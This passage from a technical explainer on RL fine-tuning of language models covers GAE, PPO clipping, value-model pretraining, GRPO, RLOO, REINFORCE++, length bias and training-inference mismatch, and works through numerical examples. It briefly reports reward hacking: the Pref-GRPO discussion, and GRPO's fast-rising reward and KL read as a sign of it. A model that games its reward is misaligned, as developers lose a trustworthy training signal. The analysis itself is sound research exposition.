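| Token | Log-ratio | Reward $r_t$ | Predicted value | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage | Value target |
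|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.010 | 0.8 | 0.090 | 0.605 | 1.405 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.542 | 1.442 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.020 | 1.0 | 0.180 | 0.460 | 1.460 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.495 | 1.2 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 1.495 |

The advantages are easiest to compute backwards, starting from the last one, which is 0.295. The third is then 0.180 + 0.95 × 0.295 = 0.460, and so on. The last column is the advantage plus the old prediction, which serves as a better training target for the value model.

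The value of $\lambda$ sets how much the advantage estimates rely on the value model. At $\lambda = 0$, the first token's advantage would be its own surprise, 0.09, which depends almost entirely on two predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the predictions in the middle cancel, and the advantage is 0.67, the total reward that followed (1.47) minus the first prediction (0.8). This estimate is right on average even if the value model is poor, but it includes all the random variation from the later tokens.

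### Whitening the advantages

PPO normally whitens the advantages over all tokens in the batch before using them, which gives them a mean of zero. According to Lambert, batches with uniformly high or low rewards would otherwise produce outsized gradients.

Suppose the batch mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The four normalized advantages are then 0.41, 0.28, 0.12 and −0.21. PPO now lowers the probability of the end marker, even though its original advantage was positive, because that advantage was below the batch mean. This does little harm over many samples, since the batch mean acts as one more baseline.

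Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. If the value model predicts nearly everything correctly, most advantages are close to zero and most of what remains is noise, which whitening scales up to unit variance. It also doesn't help with prompts on which the reward model barely separates the responses, because the mean and standard deviation come from the whole batch, so those prompts still have smaller advantages than the rest.

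### The clipped objective

Sampling text requires a lot of compute, so the program usually takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the text. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the text, and maximises the average of $\rho_t \hat A_t$. At the first step, every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the policy gradient.

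The correction is incomplete. It reweights each token but ignores the fact that changing early tokens also changes the text that later tokens follow. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much this can matter. Let $\xi$ be the largest possible size of the reward, $T$ the maximum length and $D$ the largest share of probability that the update moves between tokens at any one position (the total variation distance). They prove that

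$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \text{predicted improvement} - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

For responses of 1,000 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, moving 0.1% of the probability makes the last term about 2, which is the full range of the reward. So for long responses, the bound guarantees almost nothing, even for tiny updates. A second bound in the same paper uses the average change instead of the largest, but it helps only if most positions hardly change.

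In practice PPO relies on a rule of thumb. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed this objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$ with the nearer endpoint. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, there are four cases to consider.

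| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | Lowers the token's probability |
| +0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Raises the token's probability |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | None |

A token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.3 has already become 30% more likely. The objective is flat there, so the token contributes no gradient. With a negative advantage, a ratio of 1.3 means that the token's probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates for other tokens, and the gradient still pushes it back down. The formula takes a minimum to preserve this corrective gradient, which would otherwise vanish too. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested a version without the minimum and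 found that it performed extremely badly.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robots, scaling the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while several versions that used a KL penalty instead averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, because one robot ended up far worse than random. These were small networks learning to move limbs, so the test is stronger evidence that some limit is needed than that 0.2 is the right one for language.

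The value model learns from the same batch by squared error. Many implementations clip it too:

$$L^{V} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max\big((V - \hat G_t)^2,\; (\mathrm{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - \hat G_t)^2\big)\Big]$$

Here $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction from the rollout and $\hat G_t$ is the value target from the last column of the episode's table. For the first token, the old prediction is 0.8 and the target is 1.405. Once the prediction passes 1.0, the loss is flat, so this token no longer raises the prediction until the next batch. This clip looks like the one on the ratio, but it limits a value in units of reward, while the ratio has no units. If someone multiplies all the scores by ten and leaves $\epsilon$ unchanged, the value model takes about ten times as many batches to correct the same relative error.

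### Why clipping does not bound drift

A token's probability can change by more than 20% in one iteration despite clipping. Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost every control task they studied, even though the upper limit was 1.2. Clipping removes only the token's own contribution to the gradient. Updates for tokens in similar contexts can still move its probability because their gradients are similar, and optimisers with momentum keep moving in the direction of earlier steps. In a check of a million samples, Wang and colleagues found that the overall gradient pointed in a direction that would move a clipped ratio further outside the range in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. A single large step can also move a token's ratio from inside the range to far outside it, where its own gradient is zero and cannot bring it back.

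Even if the ratio stayed in range, the probabilities of other tokens could change greatly. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy sampled the first. An update leaves the first at 0.5, raises the second to almost 0.5 and cuts the third to one in a million. The ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence of the new policy from the old at this position is about 2.3 nats, and it grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove this in general for three or more actions. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) adds that bounded ratios would bound the total variation distance, but that in practice the ratios often aren't bounded.

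Ratios are also a poor measure of how much a change matters. Qi and colleagues give two examples. When a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the probability moves, but the ratio is 0.808, so PPO doesn't clip it. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, only about 1% moves, but the ratio is 100, so PPO clips it. They replaced the ratio test with an estimate of how much probability the update moves. In training on maths problems with verifiable rewards, their version was more stable and reached higher scores than ratio clipping.

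Finally, the clipping limit resets with every batch. A token whose probability grows by 20% per iteration goes from 0.01 to 0.95 in 25 iterations without PPO ever clipping it. Clipping loosely limits how fast the policy changes, but it does not limit the total change from the starting policy, which is the purpose of the KL penalty.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each training pass to reduce its reliance on any one unit. This causes problems in PPO because two passes over the same text with the same weights give different probabilities. If a token has a log-probability of −2.0 in the first pass and −1.7 in the second, its probability ratio is already $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$, and PPO treats it as having moved too far before any update. Dropout also distorts the KL penalty, because the policy appears to differ from the reference model even when the two are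 identical.

Huang and colleagues therefore turn dropout off for PPO and, for consistency, for the earlier SFT and reward-model training. In the original PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues listed incompatibility with dropout among the drawbacks of PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization, so someone who had read only that paper might well leave dropout on.

### Starting the value model

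The value model, which many papers call the critic, is usually another copy of the language model that outputs a single number, as *Le Critique* (2026) describes. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, Lambert estimates that the four networks (policy, value model, reference model and reward model) take up about 56 gigabytes of memory in 16-bit precision, not counting the extra memory that training needs.

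*TPPO* (2026) points out that the value model estimates the reward of continuations written by the policy that generated the rollout, so the correct estimate changes with each policy update. Some teams therefore give the value model a higher learning rate than the policy.

The value model needs to make reasonable predictions from the start of training. Stiennon and colleagues initialized it with the reward model's weights, and Huang and colleagues did the same. They cite earlier evidence that this improves the first policy updates and reduces drift. Starting from the SFT model with a random output layer takes fewer resources, but Lambert warns that it makes early training unstable.

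A less obvious drawback of copying the reward model is that the value model can misassign credit early in training. For the summary quoted earlier from Huang and colleagues, it would start out predicting −4.87 after the first token, 0.24 after the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end token. With no KL penalty and $\lambda = 1$, the second token's advantage is $0.65 - (-4.87) = 5.52$, while the end token's is $0.65 - 0.24 = 0.41$. The second token gets about thirteen times as much credit as the end token only because nobody trained the reward model to score unfinished text.

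Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found this pattern when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length about competition maths. Early tokens had much larger advantages than late ones. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward did not directly favour short responses, because it was an automatic check of the final answer, 1 if right and −1 if wrong. Yuan and colleagues blame the inflated early advantages, but they do not show in detail how these would shorten responses. For that to happen, an end marker arriving early would need a high advantage of its own. The stronger evidence for their explanation is that the collapse disappeared when they trained the value model properly before updating the policy.

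Huang and colleagues' larger summarisation models did well with the same kind of initialisation, probably for two reasons. Their responses had at most 53 tokens, which left less room for errors to build up. Their value model also started as a copy of the network that supplied the reward, so its predictions near the end of a summary were roughly right from the first batch. Yuan and colleagues started from a reward model but took their rewards from a checker, which may have used a different scale. Consistent with this, their value model's error during pretraining fell quickly at first, which they attribute to the model adjusting the range of its predictions, and then slowly, as it learned which tokens made a correct answer more likely.

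### A final reward that fades

A second problem is that a $\lambda$ below 1 weakens the effect of the final score on early tokens. In the GAE sum, the score has weight $\lambda^k$ for a token $k$ steps before the end. With $\lambda = 0.95$, that weight is about 7% at the start of a 53-token summary, 0.6% at 100 tokens before the end, and effectively zero at a thousand.

This fading would not matter if the value model were accurate, because each helpful token would raise the predicted value and get the credit it deserved from that increase. But the standard value target is the GAE advantage plus the old prediction, so the score fades from the target in the same way. Early predictions are then trained almost entirely on later predictions, including their mistakes. The default λ of 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout the episode and adding them all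 up is noisy, whereas a language model's response normally gets one score, at the end.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. Before reinforcement learning, in a step they call value pretraining, they froze the policy and trained the value model on its responses with $\lambda = 1$, so that the target for every prediction was the actual outcome. During reinforcement learning, they kept $\lambda = 1$ for the value targets but used a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. Squared-error training seems to tolerate noisy targets better than the policy gradient does.

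*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, adds a $\lambda$ that depends on the response length $l$, $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha l)$ with $\alpha = 0.05$, and makes four other changes that do not concern the value model. Both papers use verifiable rewards and report accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition. The last row gives the best competing method without a value model, which is GRPO in the first column and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, in the second.

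| Version | Yuan and colleagues, 8,000-token limit | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6% | 5% |
| Complete method without value pretraining | not reported | 11% |
| Complete method without separate λ | 29.4% | 33% |
| Complete method without length-dependent λ | not applicable | 45% |
| Complete method | 41.9% | 60% |
| No value model | 35.8% | 50% |

With a 16,000-token limit, Yuan and colleagues' method reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

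Value pretraining matters most. Without it, the model in *VAPO* collapsed as it did under plain PPO and answered questions without reasoning first. Too much value pretraining can also hurt. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, policies trained for 100 steps of reinforcement learning scored 20.6% after 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150. They suspect overfitting at 150 steps, but the test had only a few dozen questions, so a difference of five points could easily be chance.

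The evidence for separate values of $\lambda$ is harder to interpret. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues held $\lambda$ at 1 for the value model and varied it for the policy. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The run without separate $\lambda$ also scored 29.4%, and two of its other three test scores match those of the run at 1, so it probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, the comparison shows that the policy benefits from a $\lambda$ slightly below 1, but not how much harm comes from training the value model with $\lambda$ below 1.

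The length-dependent $\lambda$ has a limited effect. It is 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000, so the weights fade over about 5% of the response, whatever its length. In a 10,000-token response, the final reward reaches back about 500 tokens instead of 20, and everything before that still depends on the value model. In responses under 400 tokens, $\lambda$ is lower than the usual 0.95, so the policy relies on the value model even more.

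*VAPO* reports three full runs that all peaked at 60% or 61% without crashing, which is better evidence of stability than most papers offer. When its seven changes are removed one at a time, the drops total 123 points, but the whole method gains only 55 points over plain PPO, so the changes must overlap or depend on one another.

None of these experiments used a learned reward model. The calculation for $\lambda$ depends only on response length and applies to any score given at the end of a response. The initialisation bias should also occur with long responses in RLHF, but the gains may differ in size.

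### Values that stay flat

Pretraining gives the value model a better start, but its predictions can still be too coarse to show which tokens mattered. To check a prediction, researchers can stop a response partway through, have the policy finish it many times, and count how often it succeeds. *VinePPO* (2024) used this method on maths problems and found that PPO's value model was barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps. It replaced the value model with estimates from the continuations, which improved results but requires much more sampling.

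Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, studied how the value model's predictions change within a response. The true chance of success often jumped at a particular step, while the predicted value hardly moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. As training went on, the value model got better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. They saw similar smoothing in a simple maze game, and it got worse as the maze grew.

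Part of their explanation is an identity. With $\lambda = 1$ and one final reward $R$, every token in a response has the same target, and the average squared error splits in two:

$$\frac1T \sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac1T \sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

Here $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over the response. The second term is the variance of the predictions, so each response on its own pulls them towards a constant. Li and colleagues call this an implicit variance penalty. The name is a little misleading, because over enough responses the true values still minimise the expected loss. The identity implies, however, that a value model with limited data or capacity can lower its loss considerably by learning one number per response. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens, whose contexts are almost the same, produce almost the same gradient,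 which reinforces this tendency.

Flat value predictions make $\lambda$ hard to choose. At $\lambda = 1$, every token gets nearly the same advantage, which reflects little more than whether the whole response was good, even though PPO uses a fourth network to compute it. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the surprise is close to zero everywhere except at the last token, and a token 100 steps earlier gets only 0.6% of that token's advantage. Li and colleagues propose training the value model on only three widely spaced tokens per response. This cut the value model's error by 36% when measured 30% of the way through a response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%, and the resulting policies scored higher on maths. These experiments again used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

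Other teams are also trying to repair the value model. *Le Critique* gives it information that the policy does not have, such as a reference solution. This leaves the policy gradient unbiased, since a baseline may use anything that does not depend on the token chosen. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that methods with a value model learn more from each sample than methods without one. It also finds that generative value models, which write their estimate as text, do better in the long run than the usual kind, which output a number. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen, well-trained value model as the only reward. The policy first did better than one trained with real answer checks, then lost the gain. *Le Critique* notes, however, that methods without a value model often perform better than methods whose value model fits poorly.

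## Updates that need no value model

Before the first token of a response, PPO's value model predicts the average reward the policy will get on the prompt. Several algorithms drop the value model and instead estimate this average by sampling multiple responses to the prompt and averaging their scores. But they give every token in a response the same credit, or nearly the same.

### Other responses as the baseline

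REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, treats the whole response as one action. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward after the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline, its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training. It takes almost no computation, but it is the same for every prompt, so it cannot adjust for easy prompts or for the arbitrary zero point that the Bradley-Terry loss gives each prompt's scores.

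REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $K$ responses to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\big(R_i - \bar R\big)$$

Any reward offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels. Lambert explains that leaving out the response's own reward keeps the gradient unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on the response it is applied to. The right-hand form shows that including that reward would only shrink all the advantages by the same factor. With four responses, the baseline is an average of three scores, and its noise makes the variance of the advantages a third larger than it would be with a perfect per-prompt baseline. With eight responses, the variance is a seventh larger.

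Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that language model fine-tuning can tolerate this noise because it starts from a good policy. In their SFT model, after the first token of a response, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 had over 90%. Samples therefore vary much less than the size of the vocabulary suggests.

Removing the value model reduces the weights in Lambert's 7-billion-parameter example from 56 gigabytes to about 42. The total memory saving is larger, because the value model is trained and so also needs memory for gradients and optimiser state, unlike the frozen reward and reference models. Sampling several responses per prompt instead requires either more sampling or fewer prompts. A batch of 512 responses covers 512 prompts with one response each, but only 128 with four.

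The effect of losing per-token credit is harder to estimate. Suppose a summary has three accurate sentences and one that contains an invented fact, and it scores below the other summaries of the same post. RLOO lowers the probability of all four sentences. Over many samples, the probability of the accurate sentences recovers because they also appear in summaries that score well, but this takes more samples as responses get longer.

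### GRPO and REINFORCE++

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac1G \sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses per prompt. Every token in response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$, which goes into PPO's clipped objective, averaged first over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each response and then over the group:

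$$\frac1G \sum_{i} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, which a later section covers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls GRPO the mainstream choice for training policies.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, normalise over the whole batch instead, so their method works with a single response per prompt. With $r$ for the reward model's score, the advantage of token $t$ is

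$$A_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{i \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}, \qquad \tilde A_t = \frac{A_t - \text{batch mean}}{\text{batch standard deviation}}$$

All tokens in a response share the same score, but each token's advantage includes only the KL penalty from its own position onwards, so the advantages differ slightly along the response. A second version samples several responses per prompt and subtracts the group's mean before normalising over the batch.

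The table applies all four calculations to an invented batch of two prompts with four responses each, ignoring the KL penalty.

| Prompt | Score | RLOO | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | REINFORCE++ with group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | −0.020 | −1.34 | 0.29 | −0.019 |
| A | 2.01 | −0.007 | −0.45 | 0.30 | −0.006 |
| A | 2.02 | 0.007 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| A | 2.03 | 0.020 | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0.019 |
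| B | 0 | −2.00 | −1.34 | −2.11 | −1.90 |
| B | 1 | −0.67 | −0.45 | −0.91 | −0.63 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| B | 3 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 1.49 | 1.90 |

GRPO's advantages are the same for both prompts, while RLOO's are a hundred times smaller for prompt A than for prompt B. Plain REINFORCE++ raises the probability of all four responses to A because A's scores are higher on average than B's. This effect cancels out over many samples, but until then it adds noise. Subtracting the group mean first removes this effect and keeps the difference in scale between the prompts.

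### Noise at full size

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.03 means that people would prefer the best response to prompt A over the worst about 50.7% of the time, compared with 95% for prompt B. But GRPO updates the policy equally strongly in both cases. With only two responses per prompt, its advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores are equal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put this in a formula. Let each score be the response's true quality $f$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. Then

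$$\sigma^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

and GRPO scales every prompt's advantages to a variance of 1, whatever mixture of quality and noise they contain. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true differences on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, about 92% of the variance in its scores is real. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1, only 10% is real. Without the division, the second prompt's advantages would be about 30% as large as the first's. With it, they are equally large.

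To test this, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts with a learned reward model and eight responses per prompt. Removing the division raised GRPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions with GPT-4o as judge, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It raised the win rate on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%, and the responses also became slightly more varied. These results come from single runs, but the change also raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.3 and 3.5 points for two other versions of the reward. It made little difference on maths problems with rewards of 0 or 1.

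A checker is safer here partly because it can give different responses exactly the same score. If the answers to a maths problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of such responses rose from about 40% to 69% during one run, which wastes sampling but does no harm. A learned reward model almost never gives two different responses the same score, so GRPO makes a full-size update even when the responses are equally good.

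When scores in a group are nearly equal, the scaling factor becomes very large, so meaningless differences get ordinary-sized advantages. Hu and colleagues write that the advantages themselves "explode", which is not quite right, since the formula limits them to $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 1.73 in a group of four. The limit is higher when a program normalises over more items. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that got a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. The code normalised over up to 200 steps, and the extra reward produced advantages of 5 to 9. Giving that reward a smaller weight doesn't help when nothing else differs within the group, because normalising cancels the weight.

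*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the problem "illusory advantage" and blames it for reward hacking in image generators. But the division also makes the updates independent of the reward model's scale, and it speeds up learning from an accurate reward model with low variance, like the one that Razin and colleagues built. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead keeps the updates independent of scale without inflating the advantages for the noisiest prompts.

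### Dividing by response length

GRPO's loss also divides by the number of tokens in each response. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token of the short answer has a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001. Training therefore discourages the short wrong answer much more strongly, so the policy's remaining wrong answers tend to be long. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

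Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, suspected that this bias was part of the reason the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, grew steadily longer during training. Many people had read this growth as a sign of deeper reasoning. The paper proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO, which uses $R_i - \bar R$ as the advantage and divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length. Dr. GRPO is the same as RLOO apart from PPO's clipping and a constant factor.

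When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on maths questions with rewards of 0 or 1, its responses kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on five maths benchmarks much shorter, while accuracy stayed similar. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation, finding that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong answers than when it trained on right answers only.

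Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, some of them older than GRPO, so the bias does not come from dropping the value model. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text fills a fixed length. Li and colleagues correct the bias differently, dividing by the total number of tokens in the group so that every token in the group has the same weight.

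None of these experiments tested the length bias with a learned reward, where it could be more persistent. With a checker, no response gets a negative advantage once all the answers are right, but with a learned reward some responses in every group score below the group's average and so get negative advantages, however good they all are.

Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation when rewards are 0 or 1, because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the weight $1/\sigma$ is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 3 at $p = 1/8$. Whether this is a defect depends on the aim. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 6,000 questions and found that GRPO moved relatively faster on those near either extreme and brought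 the hardest quarter to an average solve rate of 99%. But each simulated question had its own policy, so learning one could not affect another.

### Comparisons with learned reward models

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Within each column of the table, all methods used the same reward model. The table gives the percentage of each policy's outputs that GPT-4 judged better than the reference summary or, for dialogue, the reply that people had preferred in the dataset.

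| Method | Value model | Summaries (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO clearly outperforms PPO. On Llama, RLOO with four responses leads by 32 points, but PPO recovers 20 of those points when it keeps its value model, drops clipping, and sets $\lambda$ to 1 (second row). Clipping affected under 5% of the loss, so the gap on Llama probably comes more from how PPO used its value model than from having one.

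PPO's replies on Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run failed and does not show PPO at its best. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, but this difference probably didn't matter because they chose the lowest, $10^{-6}$, for everything. They tried nothing lower, though *RewardBench 2* (2025) later used $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to train policies with PPO against 17 learned reward models. They also did not study over-optimisation, which a more efficient method may reach sooner.

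Hu and colleagues compared only methods without a value model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preferences. On a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt, while GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6 with four. ReMax, which uses the reward for the policy's greedily decoded response as its baseline, scored 45.1. Sampling several responses per prompt therefore brought no clear benefit in this comparison. GRPO's reward and KL divergence rose much faster than those of REINFORCE++. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, but GRPO's benchmark score was no worse.

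In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) report a newer comparison that includes PPO. They trained dialogue assistants against a noisy learned reward model, and GPT-4o judged how well the assistants completed users' tasks. Both standard methods collapsed, PPO to an average of 40.1% and GRPO to 36.2%, as their responses became much longer. Because both policies collapsed, the four-point difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

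Zhu and colleagues' own version of PPO limits how much information about the text can reach the value prediction, and it uses a frozen part of a language model to keep the value model sensitive to meaning. It finished at 83.8%. They report that the model scored 85.9% before reinforcement learning and 88.1% at best afterwards. If these figures use the same average, even the successful run ended 2.1 points below where it started.

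### Comparisons with verifiable rewards

When answers are checked automatically, different teams have found different methods to work best. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve competition maths problems with Python. REINFORCE++ with the group mean scored 24.1% on average, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. In the ByteDance experiments described in the previous section, PPO did best, but only after the researchers had fixed the value model.

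In an extreme test of memorisation, Hu and colleagues also trained on just 30 questions from one year's AIME competition. GRPO reached 95.0% on those questions but 0.0% on the next year's, while REINFORCE++ reached 71.0% and 2.5%. At a more realistic scale, they cite a study by Khatri and colleagues that used 16,000 GPU-hours and found normalising over the batch only "slightly superior" to normalising over each group.

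### The case for keeping PPO

Lambert lists three benefits of the extra resources PPO uses: less noisy updates, separate credit for each token, and several gradient steps per batch. GRPO also allows several steps per batch because it uses the same clipped ratios, so only the first two are reasons to prefer PPO, and both depend on a good value model. Such a model uses what it has learned from all earlier batches, whereas a group baseline is computed from a handful of responses that are then discarded. A value model also needs only one response per prompt, which helps when each episode is a long conversation or a task with many steps.

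A value model may also help with noisy rewards, as Zhu and colleagues argue, but only at some values of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ it is only a baseline, so it can reduce random variation but cannot correct for a reward model that consistently scores long responses too high. At lower $\lambda$, a value model that does not reproduce the reward model's errors could filter some of them out. However, it is trained on the reward model's scores, and an ordinary value model did not prevent PPO from failing in their experiment.

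For short responses with one learned score at the end, the published comparisons give little reason to use a value model, though they do not test PPO at its best. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO with $\lambda = 1$ still did worse than RLOO, but they did not train the value model before updating the policy, a step Yuan and colleagues later added for maths.

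## When text is sampled by one program and learned from by another

PPO, GRPO and their relatives all divide by the probability with which the policy sampled each token. In most large runs, the training program has only an approximation of that probability, because a separate program samples the responses, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights. This training-inference mismatch can by itself make a run fail. In asynchronous training, sampling continues while the weights change, so the text also comes from an out-of-date policy, a problem called staleness.

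Teams put up with using separate programs for sampling and learning because sampling is faster that way. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that vLLM, a program built for fast generation, wrote 128-token responses 12 times as fast as a standard training library with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Why the probabilities differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A language model adds up thousands of products in every layer. Generation and training software add them in different orders because they use different kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor. The order can also depend on how many other responses the processor is handling,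 so even the same program may assign different probabilities to the same text at different times.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model. After "The problem states", the generation software produced "that", while the training software gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. Most differences are far smaller. In one of the paper's training runs, the average difference in log-probability was tiny, but the largest was close to 1, or a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

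The differences are larger in mixture-of-experts models, where a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, and the rest of the calculation then uses different weights. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two programs at 6,000 positions in text from one such model. On average, the programs picked different experts in 3.7 of the 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. Among likely next tokens, 9.9% of log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5, compared with 0.003% in an ordinary (dense) model.

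Differences in a token's own routing don't explain the whole gap. Even when the experts matched in all layers, 4.5% of log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5, compared with 18.5% when the experts differed in at least seven layers. Different routing of earlier tokens may explain some of the differences that remain when the experts match, because it affects the computation for later tokens. But Yu and colleagues did not force the two programs to use the same experts in these measurements, so they cannot say how much it contributes.

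They also derive a useful identity. Let $p$ be the training software's probability for a token, $q$ the generation software's, and $\varepsilon$ the difference between their log-odds. Then

$$k = \frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

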